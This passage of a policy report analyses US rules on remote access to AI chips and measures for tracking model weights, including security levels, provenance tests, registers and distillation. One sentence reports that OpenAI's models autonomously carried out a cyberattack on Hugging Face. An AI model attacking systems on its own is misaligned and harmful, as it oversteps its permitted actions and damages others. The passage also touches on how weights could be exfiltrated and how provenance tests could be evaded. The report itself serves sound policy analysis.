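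Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May, after protests from chip companies and friendly governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told them that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

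None of this clearly covered renting. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS explicit power over remote use. The House passed the bill in September 2024 and again in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted.

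In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering, case by case, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. One condition was that buyers adopt know-your-customer procedures and list their remote users, so a rule that loosened export controls also required customer checks.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued the new rule on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because BIS already had a draft. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule and hoped to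 answer criticism.

The rule licenses chips according to how a data centre will use them. It does not license the renting of computing power itself, which would have contradicted the advice of 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

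BIS will review applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, the owner or operator has to get a licence then. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires.)

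Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A customer therefore crosses the threshold with its 759th H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3), which is about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it takes 334 chips.

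That is small by the standards of the leading AI companies, and less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the 2023 order, but it is enough to build a serious model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. On 758 such chips, the same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, if it ran as efficiently.

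The total covers all "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between connected buildings in different towns. Export rules usually ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but the November rule does not, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them.

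The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

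The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The public can comment until 19 January. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

### One customer under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 800 H100s to Kestrel, a fictional start-up in Singapore. Half the chips are in Johor and half are near Kuala Lumpur, on a shared network that balances work between the two sites.

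Kestrel's registration, address and bank are in Singapore. When the operator asks who owns it, Kestrel names a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a company with headquarters in Hangzhou. The ultimate parent is Chinese, so Kestrel counts as a covered customer. Its 800 chips total 12,659,200 TPP, which is over the threshold. The operator needs a licence from BIS, and has until 17 February to get one if Kestrel was already a customer on 19 November.

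Small changes to the facts alter the answer:

| Change | Does the operator need a licence to serve Kestrel? |
|---|---|
| The ultimate parent is in Osaka | No |
| The parent is in Osaka, but Kestrel's own headquarters are in Shanghai | Yes |
| Kestrel is independent, and a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of it | Probably not, but the operator has to look into the stake |
| The two sites are not linked | No, since each provides only 6.3 million TPP |
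| Kestrel only recommends products for an online shop | No |
| The parent is in Osaka now, and a Chinese company buys it next year | Probably yes, from then on |

When the operator orders more chips, the exporter needs a separate licence to send them because the data centres are in Malaysia, even if all the operator's customers are Malaysian hospitals. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia would be exempt from that requirement, but it would still need a licence to serve Kestrel.

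### What operators and governments say

The governments most affected have mostly promised to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and his ministry would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted clarification on licensing and services to third parties. A Thai vice-minister told CNBC that her country did not want to be a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia is asking its industry about the likely effects. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access".

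The complaint about unequal treatment is understandable. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licences but Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. She adds that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' direct and indirect owners. The checks will therefore affect many more companies than the licences do, since operators must ask every client about its ownership to find the few that are Chinese-owned.

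Nobody has yet published a good estimate of the cost. By 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The pause therefore reflects the Megaspeed investigations and fear of what Washington might do. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so even a temporary pause is expensive. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls from Malaysian industry for guidance and financial help. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim.

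Lawyers' objections mostly concern vagueness. Morrison Foerster expects comments to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The official introduction refers to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in others, so an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers renting 400 chips each would be wise to count them together. The exemption for recommender systems is hard to verify, because a recommendation engine and a chatbot run on the same chips and an operator cannot reliably tell them apart from power and traffic readings. An operator that relies on the exemption has to trust the customer's description or inspect the work.

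The status of past deals is also unclear. Garekar writes that supplying Chinese companies from these data centres was not illegal before 16 November. BIS takes a stricter view of some earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions significant but contestable. The May guidance allowed "bona fide operators" to keep using their chips until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS neither defined the term nor set a timetable.

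Enforcement depends heavily on other countries' police and customs officers. In an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there and found server racks without their chips. Malaysia says it has received no evidence that tenants of its data centres re-exported chips. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators did little to help its own inquiry. In the rule, BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from them, tightening their chip licences, or blacklisting companies.

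The rule also has gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators, for a total of 2,800, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Four separate clusters are poorly suited to training one large model, but they work well for running a finished model or many small experiments. Rentals within the United States may be another gap. The licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

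### Will the rule last?

The rule does well on the factor that best explained the earlier cases. It is already in force and has no expiry date, so it needs no further decision to continue. The Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule, but its four-month delay let a new administration drop it before exporters had to change anything. The 2024 cloud proposal needed a final version that never came. Comments on the November rule may lead to amendments, but BIS can leave an interim rule in place for years.

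A change of president is the more obvious danger. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, and his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months. But Biden's officials kept and built on the 2021 order. Until the next president takes office in January 2029, a trade bargain with China is probably a bigger threat, because the administration that wrote the November rule also opened the way for H200 sales in January.

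The legal basis for these checks is hard to challenge in court but gives them little political protection. BIS relied on its general powers under a 2018 export control law, which exempts most of its rules from the usual requirements for public comment and from much judicial review. Lawsuits like those that blocked the company-ownership reports would therefore have few grounds. But no statute orders BIS to control remote access, so BIS can stop as easily as it started, as it did in May 2025 with an announcement.

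The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule but did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Backing from the White House and the Treasury helps for now, but an agency with no attachment to the rule could later let it lapse by processing licenses slowly and opening few investigations.

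As with telephone taps and bank checks, companies act as intermediaries between the government and the customers. Here, though, the cost falls mainly on foreign operators, while their American competitors avoid half of it. The foreign operators have few allies in Congress. The customers the rule targets are companies from embargoed countries, and hardly any American politician will defend them. The small number of firms involved and their nationality both make the rule more likely to survive, at least in Washington.

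Some licence requirement for large Chinese customers will probably still exist in five years. It is much less certain that operators abroad will check ownership carefully, because that depends on governments that want both American chips and Chinese business.

### Lower thresholds and domestic customers

A lower threshold would close some of the gaps and bring in a different kind of customer. The table assumes a rent of $2.50 an hour for each H100, running all month:

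| Threshold (TPP) | H100s needed to reach or pass it | Monthly rent | Typical customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 | 759 | $1.4 million | AI developer or large company |
| 1,200,000 | 76 | $140,000 | Start-up or well-funded laboratory |
| 126,592 | 8 (one server) | $15,000 | Small company or university group |
| 15,824 | 1 | $1,800 | Student or hobbyist |

A company that spends $1.4 million a month on computing already signs contracts, passes credit checks and talks to a salesperson, so asking about its parent company adds little to the process. People who rent a single chip sign up online in a few minutes. If they had to show a passport and name their owners, the check would start to resemble the company-ownership reports. The cost per customer would also matter more, because a $200 ownership check is trivial against $1.4 million but more than a tenth of the $1,800 monthly rent for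 one chip. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers customers who rent fewer of them. Reaching 12 million TPP takes 759 H100s but fewer than half as many B200s.

Identity checks on Americans who rent chips within the United States would lack most of the advantages of the November rule. Export law does not cover these rentals, and the emergency power behind the 2021 order concerns foreign threats. The 2023 order did cover domestic companies, under the Defense Production Act, but it lasted fifteen months. A lasting domestic scheme would probably need an act of Congress. The courts might not be much of an obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no constitutional protection for the records their banks keep about them, though it has since narrowed that principle for phone-location data.

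Congress revived the identity checks for banks without the 1998 questions about customers' money and habits, which suggests that a similarly limited rule for computing power could pass. Identity checks above a high threshold would probably meet little resistance. Monitoring what customers run is the counterpart of the 1998 questions, and reports on ordinary customers' workloads would unite cloud companies, universities, start-ups and civil liberties groups against the scheme, much as the 1998 proposal united banks and their customers.

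## Tracking and controlling model weights

A Chinese company that cannot rent enough chips to train a leading model could try to get the weights of a finished one. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without paying for training, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Location checks and customer checks cover hardware, so they don't show who has the file.

Four separate measures go by the name of weight tracking:

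| Measure | Who runs it | What it can detect | Use once a copy is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs and copy controls | The developer | Unusual reading or sending of the file | May show how the copy left |
| Marks and origin tests | The owner or a researcher | That a suspect model descends from a known one | Evidence against whoever uses it |
| Register of powerful models | A government | Which companies have trained such models | Identifies the likely owner |
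| Export licences | A government | What exporters declare or investigators find | Grounds to prosecute the exporter |

None of these measures can retrieve a stolen copy of the weights, and a thief doesn't need much hardware to use one. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would fill 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power starts at 759 chips. Serving millions of users would take far more chips than two servers hold, but a group that wanted the model for its own hacking would not need them.

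### Guarding the file

A developer can't keep its weights offline, because every data centre that answers customers needs a copy. It can restrict who may read the file, require a second person's approval and log every access. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. Copying the 1-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 13 minutes. With outgoing traffic capped at 1 megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to respond to an alarm. Text answers to customers are small enough to fit under such a cap. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic to protect its weights.

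Insiders are harder to stop. A traffic cap doesn't prevent someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and an intruder with an employee's password looks like the employee in the logs. The intruder may also be an AI system. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out.

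The usual measure of this kind of security is a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers who work for governments. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had already conceded in its own risk report in August that its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, adding that no leading developer did better.

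Developers have a strong reason to prevent theft, though perhaps not a strong enough one. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access, which could slow development (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A developer would bear any delay alone, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

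Two existing laws address model security, but neither sets a RAND security level. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

### Testing where a model came from

One way for an owner to check whether a rival is running a stolen copy of its model is to plant a mark in the weights before any theft. *iSeal* (2025) describes a mark that responds only to a secret key, so a thief can't find and remove it by guessing. In tests, the method distinguished marked from unmarked models every time, with little loss in the models' performance.

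The other way is to look for traits that a copy inherits naturally, much as a teacher spots copied homework by its mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, do it like this:

1. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model, with the answer options in several different orders.
2. They keep 40 questions that the model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.
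3. They put those 40 to the suspect model and count the matching mistakes.

The trial covered 770 pairs of public models, 98 related and 672 unrelated. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of the unrelated pairs (about six), the test detected 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 87.8 percent.

Error rates like these depend heavily on test conditions. On the same pairs, an older method called Model Provenance Testing caught only 19 percent. But when Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran that method on their own collection in *Witness Overlap*, it found 146 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated ones. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in prompt format. The older methods did badly when the original model received plain text and the suspect model received chat messages, and much better when both received plain text.

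Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high for a search. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 public models, 50 of which descend from a stolen one. The test would flag about 44 of the 50 and about 100 unrelated models, so about three in ten flags would be correct. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone on the basis of their score alone. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and a thief who knew the question set could train the model to answer differently.

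Two other methods put a limit on false accusations. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of possible ancestors. With 50 candidates, two of them real ancestors, the group included both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 members on average. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the tendency of models to memorize late training examples better than early ones. Developers shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model would match the original's order only by chance, and the owner can calculate the probability of such a match. This requires the owner to have kept a record of the order.

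These tests show that two models are related but not which came first, so a thief could claim to be the victim. Li and colleagues work out which came first by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two developers each retrain the same parent model, making equally large changes in unrelated directions. The two children lie at right angles when measured from the parent, but the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart when measured from either child. The parent is therefore the model from which the angle between the other two is largest. This rule picked the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of decisions on 176 models. But it requires the suspect's weights, which a thief who offers the model only over the internet never has to hand over.

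### Registering powerful models

A register records who has trained a model above some size, usually measured by the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The United States briefly had a similar requirement under President Biden's 2023 executive order. A register depends on honest reporting, although cloud companies can often tell when a customer has used that much computing power. It does not track copies of a model, so someone who stole one would not appear in it.

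### The short life of 4E091

The United States also tried to require licenses for exporting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mostly dealt with chips, created Export Control Classification Number 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand H100 chips running at a third of their top speed need about five weeks to perform that many operations.

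Officials exempted published weights, saying that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. They also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a licence would protect little when foreigners could already download a better model. Oddly, a company needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to a firm in Shenzhen but could post the same file online, where that firm could download it. That makes sense only if companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and at the time most did.

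Faegre Drinker, a law firm, notes that a companion rule extended category 4E091 to certain weights produced abroad with American technology. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when a customer was the US subsidiary of a foreign company and would receive the finished weights. This addressed a gap that the November 2026 rule leaves open. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in Virginia, and without 4E091 it does not need that licence to send the resulting weights home.

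BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before most of it was due to apply, so no exporter ever had to comply. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told his enforcement officials not to enforce it. The government said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a research firm. Both complaints fit the chip quotas much better than the weights category, which would have affected a handful of companies.

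The category, 4E091, was still in the regulations in November 2025, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the announcement was a rule, according to Pillsbury. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a rule to replace parts of the old one, then withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS explained only that it was formalising the 2025 decision and that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Its press release did not mention weights, and the reaction from industry and foreign governments was almost entirely about chips and renting.

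### Training on another model's answers

The most prominent dispute of 2026 about copying models is over distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's weights never leave their owner's servers, so access logs record no theft, and an export licence for weights would not apply.

In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they took billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through resellers that hid who the customers were, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

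The agencies probably know more than they published, but parts of the published case are careless. They say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although those models came out in August and September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot allegedly drew on, although OpenAI gives that model away under a licence that lets people build on it. These errors weaken the claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development, though they don't disprove the general accusation. Supporting the "critical core" claim would take careful evidence of what each company gained from distillation.

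Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale adds that direct extraction may be fairly easy to stop, but that developers can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is much harder to prevent.

The agencies' remedies resemble bank monitoring. They want American AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, share information with cloud companies, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspects. If a company wrongly suspected a legitimate heavy user, that user would get worse answers without knowing why. Like the 1998 bank proposal, these measures could affect ordinary customers, while weight tracking mostly does not.

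### How far the encryption comparison goes

In the 1990s the government also tried to license exports of encryption software, which people could copy for free. There is good evidence for expecting controls on model weights to fail the same way. Foreign companies sold strong encryption then, and Chinese companies publish strong models now. Researchers say these releases are closing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Fixed limits on key length or training operations become outdated. In 2000, the government began letting people post encryption source code if they notified it, and 4E091 exempted published weights from the start. The earlier court rulings on code as speech would also give publishers of weights a starting point for a legal challenge.

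The case against comparing model weights to encryption software is that only a few companies can make leading models, and those that keep their models closed want the weights secret. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, whereas training a leading model takes a fortune and tens of thousands of chips. Encryption companies fought export rules because they wanted to sell their software abroad. A company with a closed model can sell the model's answers abroad without sending the weights, and it loses a great deal if they leak. The free-speech argument against controls is also weaker for weights. Judges protected source code because programmers read and write it, but nobody reads a file of a trillion numbers.

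The comparison with encryption controls therefore holds for weights that somebody wants to publish, but mostly fails for weights that the owner wants to keep private. 4E091 covered only closed weights, so it failed for different reasons than the encryption controls did. A new administration dropped it along with a chip rule that the administration disliked.

### Which measures could last

4E091, the export control on closed model weights, was weak on two of the stronger factors in program survival, because no statute required it and its compliance date fell after a change of party in the White House. A future administration could restore the licence requirement with little resistance, since the few companies covered already guard their weights, but a later one could drop it just as easily. A requirement set by a statute with no expiry date would be more likely to last.

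Security duties inside laboratories are more likely to survive, because they mainly involve monitoring employees with access to the weights, a small group that expects it, and the companies do the work. Developers would probably fight requirements at level 4 or 5, where the delays that Rosen describes would be greater than they would accept voluntarily. A register is cheap and covers few companies, so it would probably survive if Congress wrote it into law.

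Control of published weights scores worst. Few companies can control how someone uses a downloaded file, and officials would need the cooperation of Hugging Face, foreign hosts and everyone who already has a copy. Universities, start-ups and the companies that release open models would object. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that supporters of open weights had already organised an open letter by August 2026. An American ban on publication would leave Chinese models available and could stop only new releases. Such a ban would probably come only after a disaster that investigators could trace to an open model.
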